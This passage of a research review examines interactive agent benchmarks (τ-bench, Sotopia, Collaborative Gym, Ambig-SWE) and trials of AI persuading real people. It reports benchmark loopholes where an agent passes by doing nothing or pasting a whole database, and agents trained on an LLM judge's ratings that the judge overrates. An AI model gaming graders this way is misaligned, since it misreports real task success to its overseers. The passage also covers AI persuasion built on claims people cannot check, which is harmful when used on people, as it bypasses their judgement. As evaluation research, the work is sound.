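The personas are meant to make how an agent asks matter more. Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each telecom task an "easy" customer, a "hard" one or one with no persona. The easy customer is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who confirms that she has understood each step, and the hard one is the retired librarian. As expected, agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian, but customers with no persona were, surprisingly, about as difficult as the librarian or more so. Each of the three groups had different tasks, about 38 on average, so some of these differences may reflect the tasks instead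 of the customers. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not explicitly model the knowledge gap between experts and novices.

*MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) extended these tests to voice and varied whether the agent received a description of the customer's persona. The description did not reliably help. According to both language-model judges, agents given the description did worse on one measure, how often they reached the goal despite speech-recognition errors. This evidence is weak because it depends on the judges and because both versions of the agent could still try to influence the customer.

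### The no-user and oracle-plan conditions

Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three conditions. In the default condition, the agent works with the customer. In the no-user condition, the agent works alone and gets all the customer's tools, the criterion for success and a written summary of the problem. In the oracle-plan condition, the agent again works with the customer but gets the full list of correct tool calls for both sides, so it doesn't have to work out what is wrong.

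GPT-4.1 passed 34% of tasks in the default condition, 18 percentage points less than without a customer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, passed 42%, a drop of 25 points.

These drops measure how much worse agents perform when they have to work through someone else. They don't measure the capability gap, because comparison with a no-user condition, or any control that removes the partner and gives the agent the partner's tools, doesn't measure how much the agent gains by predicting the partner's reactions.

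If GPT-4.1 in the default condition counts as influence-aware, the gap between it and an influence-blind copy depends on how the copy behaves. A copy that asked for all the same repairs out of habit would also pass 34%, so the gap would be zero. A silent copy would repair almost no phones, so the gap would be close to 34 points. The drop from the no-user condition to the default condition is 18 points in both cases.

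Part of the drop may come from the simulated customer's mistakes. Barres and colleagues found mistakes serious enough to prevent success in 6% of telecom conversations, which could explain up to six of the 18 points.

In the default condition, success fell to nearly zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The difference between the no-user and default conditions also shrank, from 30 or 40 points on the shorter tasks to under 20 on the longer ones. Agents fail more of the longer tasks even without a customer, so there are fewer successes for a customer to prevent. The smaller difference therefore doesn't show that customers become easier to work with as repairs get longer.

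The oracle plan is more informative about working with people because it keeps the customer. It helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so part of the difficulty in the default condition was working out the repair. Any failures that remain when the agent has a correct plan must come from carrying it out, which the agent does largely through the customer. Barres and colleagues also tried a more detailed policy document that set out the troubleshooting steps. It slightly improved results in the other two conditions but worsened them with the oracle plan, perhaps because the agent had two sets of directions to reconcile.

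A small change to this condition would make it a closer test of the capability gap. One agent would read the steps of the oracle plan aloud in order, and another would have the same plan but could rephrase, reassure and check. Both would know the repair and face the same customer, so the difference in their results would show how much adapting to the customer helps. The first agent would still have the weakness of any scripted blind control.

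### Mistakes by the simulated customer

Barres and colleagues checked their simulator by having two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The annotators looked for turns in which the simulated customer broke the general guidelines, departed from its instruction, misused a tool, or said something unnatural or inconsistent. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and benign otherwise.

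| Tasks | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone, which leaves the customer less to make up. In all eight telecom errors, the customer agreed to be transferred to a human colleague but ended the conversation before the agent could make the transfer. Similarly, a retail customer confirmed a change to her order and ended the conversation in the same message.

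The airline errors were more varied, and in most of the critical ones the simulated customer forgot an instruction. One customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if his outbound flight was unavailable. It was, but he accepted the AI agent's offer to search for other flights instead, which made the task impossible to complete. Simulated customers who comply too easily make influence harder to measure, and in this case the compliance counted against the agent.

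Yao and colleagues had blamed the standard simulator for far fewer failures, only 2% in a sample of 50 failed airline conversations. The figure for three alternative designs was 2% or 4%. In the later study, GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of airline tasks. If each of the 13 critical errors per 100 conversations caused a separate failure, the simulator would account for roughly 30% of failures. The two studies used different models as the customer and different review procedures, so their figures need not match, but the earlier estimate now looks too optimistic.

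The errors also vary with the set-up. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts the tasks to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of airline tests, the simulated customer's most common critical error in each of the five languages (Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Chinese and Filipino) was making something up.

These mistakes limit how high any agent can score, especially on pass^k. If 13% of conversations go wrong at random, a flawless agent gets a pass^1 of 87% and a pass^4 of 57%. If the same 13% of tasks go wrong every time, its pass^4 stays at 87%. A steep fall in pass^k as k increases can therefore come from an inconsistent simulated customer as well as an inconsistent agent.

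A low error rate doesn't show that the simulated customer is realistic. The annotators mostly checked whether it followed its script, and they had no real customer to compare it with. A real customer who gets bored, guesses, or falsely tells the agent he has restarted the phone would break the simulator's rules.

### Credit for doing nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are intentionally impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a ticket change that the rules forbid, and the agent should refuse. An agent that does nothing also passes these tasks, because the correct final database is the same as the original.

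Zhu, Jin and colleagues audited ten benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) and found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were of this kind. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of the GPT-4o agent's 35%.

They also found that the check on what the agent tells the customer only tests whether certain strings of text appear in the agent's messages. On 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required text comes word for word from the database, so an agent that pastes the entire database into the chat passes.

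Impossible tasks test whether an agent can resist a customer's influence. The customer may plead or insist, and the agent fails if it gives in and changes the ticket. However, an agent that says nothing gets the same score as one that refuses. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed without the ability the task is supposed to test.

The same fault would distort the measured capability gap. Suppose an influence-aware agent passes 60% of airline tasks and a silent control passes 38%. The measured gap is 22 points, even though the silent agent has helped no customers. The telecom tasks largely avoid this problem because the program that builds them checks that no task counts as solved until every repair is done.

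An agent that does nothing still seems able to pass the database check on some airline tasks in τ²-bench. *Veritas* (2026), which generates and tests automatic checks for agent tasks, reports that the reference solutions to 24 airline tasks make no change to the database. The agent could still fail those that also require it to tell the customer something.

Stricter scoring can wrongly fail an agent. Purwar and Choudhary counted a retail task as solved only if the agent made every tool call in the reference solution. In one task, the simulated customer is supposed to ask about exchanging two products, then drop one at the last minute. In one run she dropped it early, so the agent had no reason to look it up. The agent handled the request sensibly but failed because it hadn't made that call. Checking the final state, as τ²-bench does for the telecom tasks, avoids this error.

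### Scores in 2026 and τ³-bench

Scores from 2024 and 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In the original τ²-bench results, GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks, and the best telecom scores were around 50%. In 2026, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in all three areas. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page, part of a database with results for 31 systems on this benchmark, lists it as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to tell the best systems apart.

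Corrections to the tasks make it hard to compare old and new scores exactly. According to Sierra's announcement of *τ³-Bench* (2026), the new version fixes ambiguities and incorrect expected actions in the retail, airline and telecom tasks. Many of the fixes come from an audit by Amazon, and several from the AI company Anthropic. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may therefore be due to these corrections rather than to better agents.

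The main addition is a banking domain in which the agent has to find the rules it must follow. The rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. When the domain launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Even when models were given the relevant documents, the best score was only about 40%, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later raised the first-attempt pass rate to 37.4% and pass^4 to 20.6%.

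Banking customers have tools, as telecom customers do. According to documentation from UKGovernmentBEIS, a British government account that hosts AI evaluations, the agent sometimes has to find a tool in the documents and give it to the customer. The agent therefore still has to work through another person, but a low score is weak evidence of how well it does so, because the score also depends heavily on reading and applying the documents. Sierra reports that when customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched again for the right way to escalate the case, while weaker models stuck to their original plan. An agent can adjust to a customer's mood in this way without predicting how its own words will affect that mood.

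The other addition, *τ-Voice*, extends the τ²-bench tasks to live calls in which both sides can speak at once. The simulated caller may have an accent, a bad connection or a noisy café in the background, and testers can adjust the caller's patience and how often the caller interrupts. In Sierra's launch results, voice agents passed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions. Text agents passed about 54% without extended reasoning and 85% with it. The most common problem was that voice agents misheard names and email addresses and so couldn't confirm the caller's identity. Barres wrote in May 2026 that, in about eight months, voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't use extended reasoning.

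Ordinary success rates on the telecom tasks no longer separate the strongest agents well. Raising $k$ spreads the scores out. Agents that succeed 95% and 90% of the time on every task would have pass^4 scores of 81% and 66%. But if the simulated customer still spoils 6% of conversations at random, as in 2025, even a flawless agent would score only 94% on one attempt and 78% on four. Differences between the top agents may therefore depend on random simulator errors.

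Saturation matters less for measuring the capability gap between influence-aware and influence-blind agents. If an influence-aware agent repairs nine phones out of ten, an influence-blind one can still score up to 90 points lower. For an agent that passed 34% of tasks in 2025, the gap could be at most 34 points. Strong agents also make fewer technical mistakes, so more of any difference would come from how they deal with the customer. The simulated customer is a bigger limitation, because he does almost anything a competent agent asks and wants nothing that the agent would have to talk him out of.

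## Role-play benchmarks of negotiation and persuasion

A partner is harder to influence when its goal conflicts with the agent's, as when a seller wants $90 for a chair and the agent wants to pay $80. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) is a benchmark built from situations like this, where each side has its own goal and either can refuse. Other experiments leave out the role-play and test whether an AI can change people's opinions or get them to give money away.

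### How Sotopia works

Each task has a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and someone is interested. Both players know this, but neither knows the other's goal. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. Either player can be a language model or a person.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters with jobs, personalities and secrets. They checked the scenarios by hand and threw out a tenth of them. The scenarios are cooperative, competitive or a mix of the two. Each has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

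Players know more about each other if their characters are close. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's whole profile apart from the secrets, while strangers see none of it. The profile can help a player decide how to persuade the other character. In one task, a character has to get a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Zhou and colleagues suggest appealing to good manners if the partner values conformity, and to hurt feelings if the partner is especially caring.

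The players take turns to speak, gesture, take a physical action, stay silent or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reproduces the instructions, which allow a player to leave if it has achieved its goals, feels uncomfortable or loses patience. An agent that pushes too hard can therefore lose the deal, which is very unlikely with a customer as patient as John Smith.

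A judge, usually another language model, then reads the conversation and scores each player on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the judge rates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | How far the player achieved the private goal | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | Whether the player acted naturally and in character | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge | Whether the player learned anything new and important | 0 to 10 |
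| Relationship | Whether the relationship got better or worse | −5 to 5 |
| Financial benefit | What the player gained or lost materially | −5 to 5 |
| Secrets | Whether the player kept them | −10 to 0 |
| Social rules | Whether the player broke norms or laws | −10 to 0 |

Many papers also report the average of all seven scores, which can't exceed about 5.7 because their ranges differ. A player who says nothing gets full marks for secrets and social rules, so the goal score is the better measure of influence.

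### A bargaining episode

In one Sotopia task, the buyer's target price is $454. GPT-4 sometimes opened with an offer of exactly $454. The seller then asked for more, and the final price was above the target. People playing the buyer opened lower, for example at $400, and often paid less than $454.

A low opening offer works by changing what the seller says next. Suppose, in an invented example, that the seller is asking $500 and will settle halfway between that and the buyer's first offer. Opening at $454 leads to a price of $477, and opening at $400 leads to $450. An influence-aware buyer can predict this and start low, though not so low that the seller walks away. An influence-blind buyer whose objective holds the seller's replies fixed might still start low out of habit, but its objective gives it no reason to, because the lower price comes entirely through those replies.

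GPT-4 may have read its target as the price it was supposed to offer, so its opening offer doesn't prove that it was influence-blind. It also conceded more easily than people did in other tasks. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people tended to hold out for what they wanted.

Zhou and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 on 20 of the hardest tasks. They ran 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people, without telling participants who their partner was. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 out of 10 for achieving its goals. The people it talked to averaged 5.95 and people talking to other people averaged 6.15, both significantly higher than GPT-4's average.

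This comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4. The 20 tasks were the ones it found hardest. Other models struggled with them too, but nobody had selected tasks that people found hard. The human participants were also acting, so a bad deal had no real consequences for them. The results describe a model from 2023. They also don't measure the capability gap, because people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides whether they consider their effect on a partner.

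### How much depends on the partner

Each model in the 2023 study played with several others. Averaged over partners, GPT-4 scored 7.62 for achieving its goals, GPT-3.5 scored 6.45, and the open models Llama-2 and MPT scored 5.38 and 4.10. Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners lowered every model's scores. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama-2 kept ignoring the question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed.

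The choice of partner has a large effect in later tests as well. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) paired models with copies of themselves (self-play) and with GPT-4o. On hard tasks, OpenAI's o1 scored 5.69 in self-play and 6.65 with GPT-4o. But a more capable partner doesn't always help. Over all tasks, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.91 in self-play and 6.71 with GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o conceded less. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, scored 6.99 in self-play and 7.68 with GPT-4o.

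Changing the partner can change which agent scores highest. *SocialRL* (2026) reports hard-task scores for four ways of training the same small model. With one partner, a method called Sotopia-RL came first, with a score of 6.92. With another, it came third, with 4.34, while ArCHer moved from last to second.

A goal score therefore depends on both players, so measuring one player's contribution requires comparing agents with the same partner. This makes self-play a poor way to measure the capability gap. If an experimenter compares two influence-aware players with two influence-blind ones, the partner changes along with the agent. Two blind players might miss deals that a blind buyer would have reached with an ordinary seller, and the difference in scores would then include the effect of the worse partner.

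Using one fixed partner solves that problem, but the result then depends on the choice of partner. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, and several later papers use GPT-4o. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also runs each task twice with GPT-4o, switching who speaks first, to remove any advantage from speaking order. Measuring the gap would require several partners, including some who bargain hard.

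### Can a language model judge the result?

A program can check whether a phone is connected, but deciding whether someone has achieved the goal "persuade your partner to stop texting" takes judgement. To test GPT-4 as the judge, Zhou and colleagues had several people rate the players in 200 episodes, then calculated correlations between GPT-4's scores and the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

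For goals, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings was 0.71 when a model was playing and 0.78 when a person was. A correlation of 0.71 means that GPT-4's scores account for about half the variation in the human ratings. This is good enough to compare averages over many episodes, but not to trust the score of a single one. Correlations were lower for the other dimensions. When a model was playing, they were 0.62 for financial benefit, 0.56 for relationships, 0.45 for believability, 0.33 for both knowledge and social rules, and 0.22 for secrets. When a person was playing, the correlation fell to 0.34 for financial benefit and 0.27 for believability.

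When GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters, it more often gave the higher score. It can overrate one agent more than another, which distorts the difference between their scores in a way that equal overrating would not. Training on its ratings makes this imbalance worse.

Wang, Yu and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4's conversations. They then trained it on those of its own conversations that GPT-4 rated highly for achieving goals. On hard tasks, GPT-4 rated the trained model almost as highly as the GPT-4 agent, at 5.71 against 5.89, but human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. Compared with the human raters, GPT-4 overrated the trained model by about 1.4 points and the GPT-4 agent by about 0.6.

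Training on a judge's ratings could also distort the measured capability gap between an influence-aware agent and an influence-blind copy. An influence-aware agent trained this way may learn what the judge rates highly as well as what works on its partner. A copy trained on some other objective wouldn't get that advantage, so the gap would look too large. Bargaining tasks can avoid this problem because a program can compare the agreed price with each side's target. For tasks about feelings or friendships, people would still have to rate at least a sample of the conversations.

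### One model that knows both sides

In some simulations, a single language model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared this "script" method with ordinary Sotopia play, in which each player sees only its own information. They also tested "mindreaders", separate players who could see each other's goals and secrets. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B each played 450 episodes in every condition.

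Script and mindreader conversations both got significantly higher goal scores than ordinary play. In the task of finding a mutual friend, the friend's name came up on average 13% of the way through scripted conversations, compared with 39% in ordinary play. One scripted character asked a stranger at a party almost immediately whether he knew Jacob, their mutual friend, because the model writing the script had access to both lists of friends.

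Mindreaders did about as well as scripts at finding friends but significantly worse at bargaining. A mindreader who knows the seller's lowest price still has to get the seller to accept it, whereas a scriptwriter also writes the seller's replies. Scripted bargaining ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% in ordinary play.

The mindreader condition measures how much players gain from knowing what their partner wants and knows. This gain is not a clean measure of the capability gap, because the condition changes both players at once and gives them information that an influence-blind agent could also use. For example, an agent that has seen both lists can name the mutual friend without predicting how its words will affect anyone. Part of the improvement therefore comes from better information rather than from influence.

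Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and tested it in ordinary role-play. Its sales rate rose to 93% and its bargaining scores improved a lot, but it barely got better at finding mutual friends. It had learned from the scripts to agree and to guess names, and only agreeing still worked when it couldn't see the other side's information. A simulated seller trained this way would be a poor test of persuasion, because it would accept almost any offer.

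Human raters found the scripted conversations more natural than ordinary play, where the models were long-winded. Natural-sounding dialogue is therefore weak evidence that a simulated partner makes decisions like a real one.

### Long relationships and later scores

Real negotiators often know each other, and *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) simulates this by running the same two characters through 40 consecutive episodes. When the models could read the full record of past episodes, their goal scores fell as the record grew, with GPT-4o's falling most. The models sometimes confused their current goal with an earlier one.

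A shorter memory worked much better. After each episode, the system wrote a 200- to 300-word summary of what happened, which negotiating tactics the characters used and what each learned about the other. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores. But most of the episodes didn't require any knowledge of earlier ones, so Goel and Zhu wrote five that did. On these, every model's goal scores dropped sharply, while people's held steady.

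These five harder episodes come closer than the rest to testing whether an agent can predict a particular partner. Memory could also help in some of the ordinary episodes. For example, a character who has just given to one charity may be less willing to give to another, and an agent that remembers the first donation can plan for a refusal. The evidence from the harder episodes is limited because there were only five and the models date from 2024. GPT-4 as judge also missed many lapses in believability late in the chains, until Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight common failures.

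Scores on ordinary Sotopia have since risen. Wang, Li and colleagues report some of the highest in the 2026 version of their paper. Their best agent was a further-trained Llama-3.1-8B that adjusts how much reasoning it generates before each reply, from none to predicting the outcomes of several strategies.

| Agent | All tasks, self-play | Hard tasks, self-play | All tasks, GPT-4o as partner | Hard tasks, GPT-4o as partner |
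|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 6.99 | 5.11 | 7.68 | 6.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 9.08 | 8.06 | 8.75 | 7.68 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| OpenAI o1 | 7.93 | 5.69 | 8.09 | 6.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.85 | 5.67 | 8.12 | 6.70 |

A small model beat much larger ones, but the judge was GPT-4o, whose predecessor GPT-4 had overrated specially trained models. Wang, Li and colleagues also had people compare their agent with three other trained versions. The raters preferred it on goals, relationships and financial benefit, and a check found no sign that it was exploiting the judge. This supports the claim that their training method beats similar ones, but leaves open whether people would also rate the small model above GPT-4o.

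The training method is relevant to the capability gap because it scored each reply on a language model's estimate of how much it advanced the goal, without waiting to see how the partner reacted. This resembles MONA, which trains agents using an overseer's approval. The agent learned to influence its partner in ways the evaluator could foresee, and this was enough for a very high score. Nobody compared it with a version trained on the partner's actual reactions, so it is unclear whether that would have scored higher.

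Other groups also train agents on Sotopia. *SAVOIR* (2026) describes methods that reward individual utterances, segments of a conversation or whole filtered conversations. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the same score may not mean the same thing when the judge or the number of turns differs. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5-Chat as the judge and allows each player at most five turns.

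### Persuading real people

In trials with real people, participants can report what they think or decide what to do with their own money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was a person or one of several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants weren't told which. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The effect of a persuader is the difference in final agreement between the persuader's participants and the control group, after adjusting for participants' starting views.

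To give the human persuaders a good chance, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, got about eight paid hours to research them and competed for a £1,000 first prize. The researchers paid professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm £140 an hour.

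| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate analysis, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 points after it.

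Limiting the AI to roughly human speed and length was more effective. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained 75%, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false. This suggests that the AI was more persuasive mostly because it said more. But the experiment didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so it can't show that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive.

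The 13-point effect also doesn't measure the capability gap, because the control AI discussed an unrelated topic. An influence-blind AI could still discuss the policy accurately and at length, which would change some people's minds. Measuring the gap would require comparing an AI that aims to persuade with one that aims only to inform, and the difference could be well below 13 points.

The fourth experiment measured participants' behavior. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money from 2016 to 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was about 15 pence, with an interval of 11 to 18. Like checking a phone's connection,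 measuring donations doesn't require a judge to interpret the conversation, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is easy to agree to.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When the people from the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. A gap may therefore depend on when the experimenter measures it, though this matters less for one-off actions such as reseating a SIM card.

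The trial also favoured the AI because all the conversations were in text between strangers, whereas canvassers normally meet people face to face. An experienced salesperson or a trusted friend might do better.

### Whether success with a model carries over to people

Trials like these take thousands of participants, so it would be very useful if simulated targets could replace them. The evidence is mixed.

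*Ψ-Bench* (2026) compared real people with simulated clients based on those people's descriptions of themselves. The same model tried to persuade both groups, and a language-model judge gave it similar scores with each. This is encouraging, but the judge was rating transcripts, so the scores show only that the conversations looked equally successful. The similar scores also came from a single persuader, and a simulator can match people on average while still favouring some persuaders over others.

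To track how beliefs change, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

Ordinary language models playing the target didn't reproduce this well. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, a model judge gave them 64.7 and gave real people 80.0. Simulated targets that calculated their beliefs with an explicit probability model, and used a language model mainly to read and write messages, scored 81.3. The judge is clearly imprecise, since a simulation can't really be more human than a person. More concretely, the ordinary simulated target moved slightly towards a naive persuader's position (+0.076), while the probability-based one moved slightly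 away (−0.069). The choice of simulator changed the ranking of leading models as persuaders, so it could also change the measured difference between an influence-aware agent and an influence-blind one.

The most direct evidence comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which people and OpenAI's o3 played the same persuasion game against a bot and against human targets. The target chooses among three policy proposals and lacks four of the nine facts about them. If it learns two particular missing facts, it prefers the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four, it prefers a different one. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and withhold others. It can see what the target knows and values in one condition, but has to ask or guess in the other.

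The bot was an ordinary program that responded only to relevant facts, so rhetoric had no effect on it. o3 did very well when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it couldn't. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. Yet with human targets, who either acted out the bot's preferences or judged the proposals for themselves, o3 did better than the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values.

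In the harder condition, testing on the bot would have ranked the human persuaders above o3, but with human targets o3 did at least as well as they did. The bot was deliberately unlike a person, and a language model playing the target might also be open to rhetoric, perhaps to a different degree. Still, the result shows that a persuader can be bad at working out what its target thinks and good at persuading people. o3 was trying to change the target's choice, so it wasn't influence-blind. A blind control that only removes an agent's ability to model its partner could therefore leave much of the agent's influence intact, which would make the measured capability gap too small.

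## Benchmarks of asking for help, teaching and shared work

Persuasion matters less when both sides want the same result. A traveller who asks an agent to plan a trip already wants the plan, but may not have mentioned a budget. The agent has to find out what the traveller knows and divide the work sensibly.

### A shared workspace

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on three collaborative tasks: planning a trip, analysing tables of data, and writing the "related work" section of a research paper. The agent and its partner edit the same document. Either can send several messages in a row or keep working while the other writes. A program notifies the agent when the document changes or a message arrives, and the agent chooses whether to work, write back or wait.

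In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays the partner, who has information the agent lacks. When the task is planning a trip, this may be a spending limit. When it is writing a related-work section, the partner has three to nine hints, such as required subheadings or citations. The partner can answer questions, offer feedback without being asked, edit the document or end the task, so it is much less passive than John Smith.

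Shao and colleagues built three kinds of agent on each of four language models. The autonomous agent works from the opening request and cannot send messages. The collaborative agent can also send messages and wait for its partner. The planning agent is a collaborative agent with an extra step in which it decides whether to work, send a message or wait. Its instructions for that step include a reminder not to overload its partner.

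The table compares the autonomous and planning agents built on GPT-4o. An agent delivers a result if the document isn't empty at the end. Shao and colleagues scored quality from 0 to 1, but only for delivered results. The last column therefore multiplies the delivery rate by the average quality, so that undelivered results count as zero.

| Task | Agent | Delivered | Quality if delivered | Quality overall |
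|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Autonomous | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| | Planning | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Related work | Autonomous | 96% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| | Planning | 97% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | Autonomous | 99% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | Planning | 89% | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Working with a partner improved the finished results, but the agent completed fewer attempts on two of the three tasks, and the overall advantage disappeared. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the planning agent did better overall on the travel-planning and related-work tasks and slightly worse on data analysis.

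The results with real people were better. Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, 50 per task, with the GPT-4o planning agent. They then compared each joint result with what an autonomous agent had made from the same opening request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of comparisons for travel planning (95% interval 76% to 96%), 74% for data analysis (62% to 86%) and 66% for related work (53% to 79%). These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of collaboration, because the participants were judging work they had helped to produce.

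Every session with a real person delivered a result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants making sure the task got finished. With a simulated partner, the same kind of agent delivered only 74% of travel plans. The real sessions also used live search tools instead of fixed databases, so the partner may not account for the whole difference. The simulated partner still looked realistic in another test, in which annotators compared sessions with simulated and real partners. When they felt able to say which partner was simulated, they were right only 57% of the time.

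Three of the researchers looked for failures in 150 real and 150 simulated sessions.

| Type of failure | Example | Real partners | Simulated partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | The agent works without reporting progress | 65% | 80% |
| Situational awareness | It repeats a question the partner has already answered | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | It doesn't revise its plan when circumstances change | 39% | 43% |
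| Environment awareness | It overlooks a limit of its tools | 28% | 13% |
| Personalisation | It doesn't adapt to the partner's preferences | 16% | 11% |

The five types are in the same order in both columns, which suggests that simulated partners are useful for finding an agent's faults. They are less reliable for estimating how often those faults stop the work.

### What the silent agent lacks

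The autonomous agent resembles a blind control with no message channel, but it lacks more than the ability to predict its effect on the partner. It never learns the traveller's budget, even if the traveller would have volunteered it, and it gets no feedback on its draft. It also loses the partner's own work, and real participants spent 21% to 32% of their actions working directly in the shared workspace. An influence-blind agent would still have all of this. The 86% win rate therefore shows the value of having a person involved, and the capability gap could be far smaller.

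A better control would be a one-way channel, where the partner could write to the agent and edit the document as usual, and the agent could work but not write back. Comparing this agent with an ordinary collaborative one would isolate the value of the agent's messages, although blocking its messages would still tend to overstate the gap.

The collaborative and planning agents are more closely matched, because both have the same partner and can send the same messages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on travel planning, the planning agent's extra step raised the delivery rate from 68% to 94% and quality from 0.65 to 0.68. As with any control that removes explicit partner modelling, some of the improvement may come from the extra thinking alone.

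### Noticing that something is missing

Before an agent can ask a useful question, it has to notice that it needs to ask one. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to summarize 500 reports of problems in real software projects, leaving out important details. In the full condition, the agent gets the original report. In the hidden condition, it gets only the summary. In the interactive condition, it gets the summary and can question a simulated user who has the original report. If the report doesn't contain the answer, the user says so.

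All six models solved significantly more problems in the interactive condition than in the hidden one, but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, the interactive condition's instructions told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask, because most models otherwise started work without asking.

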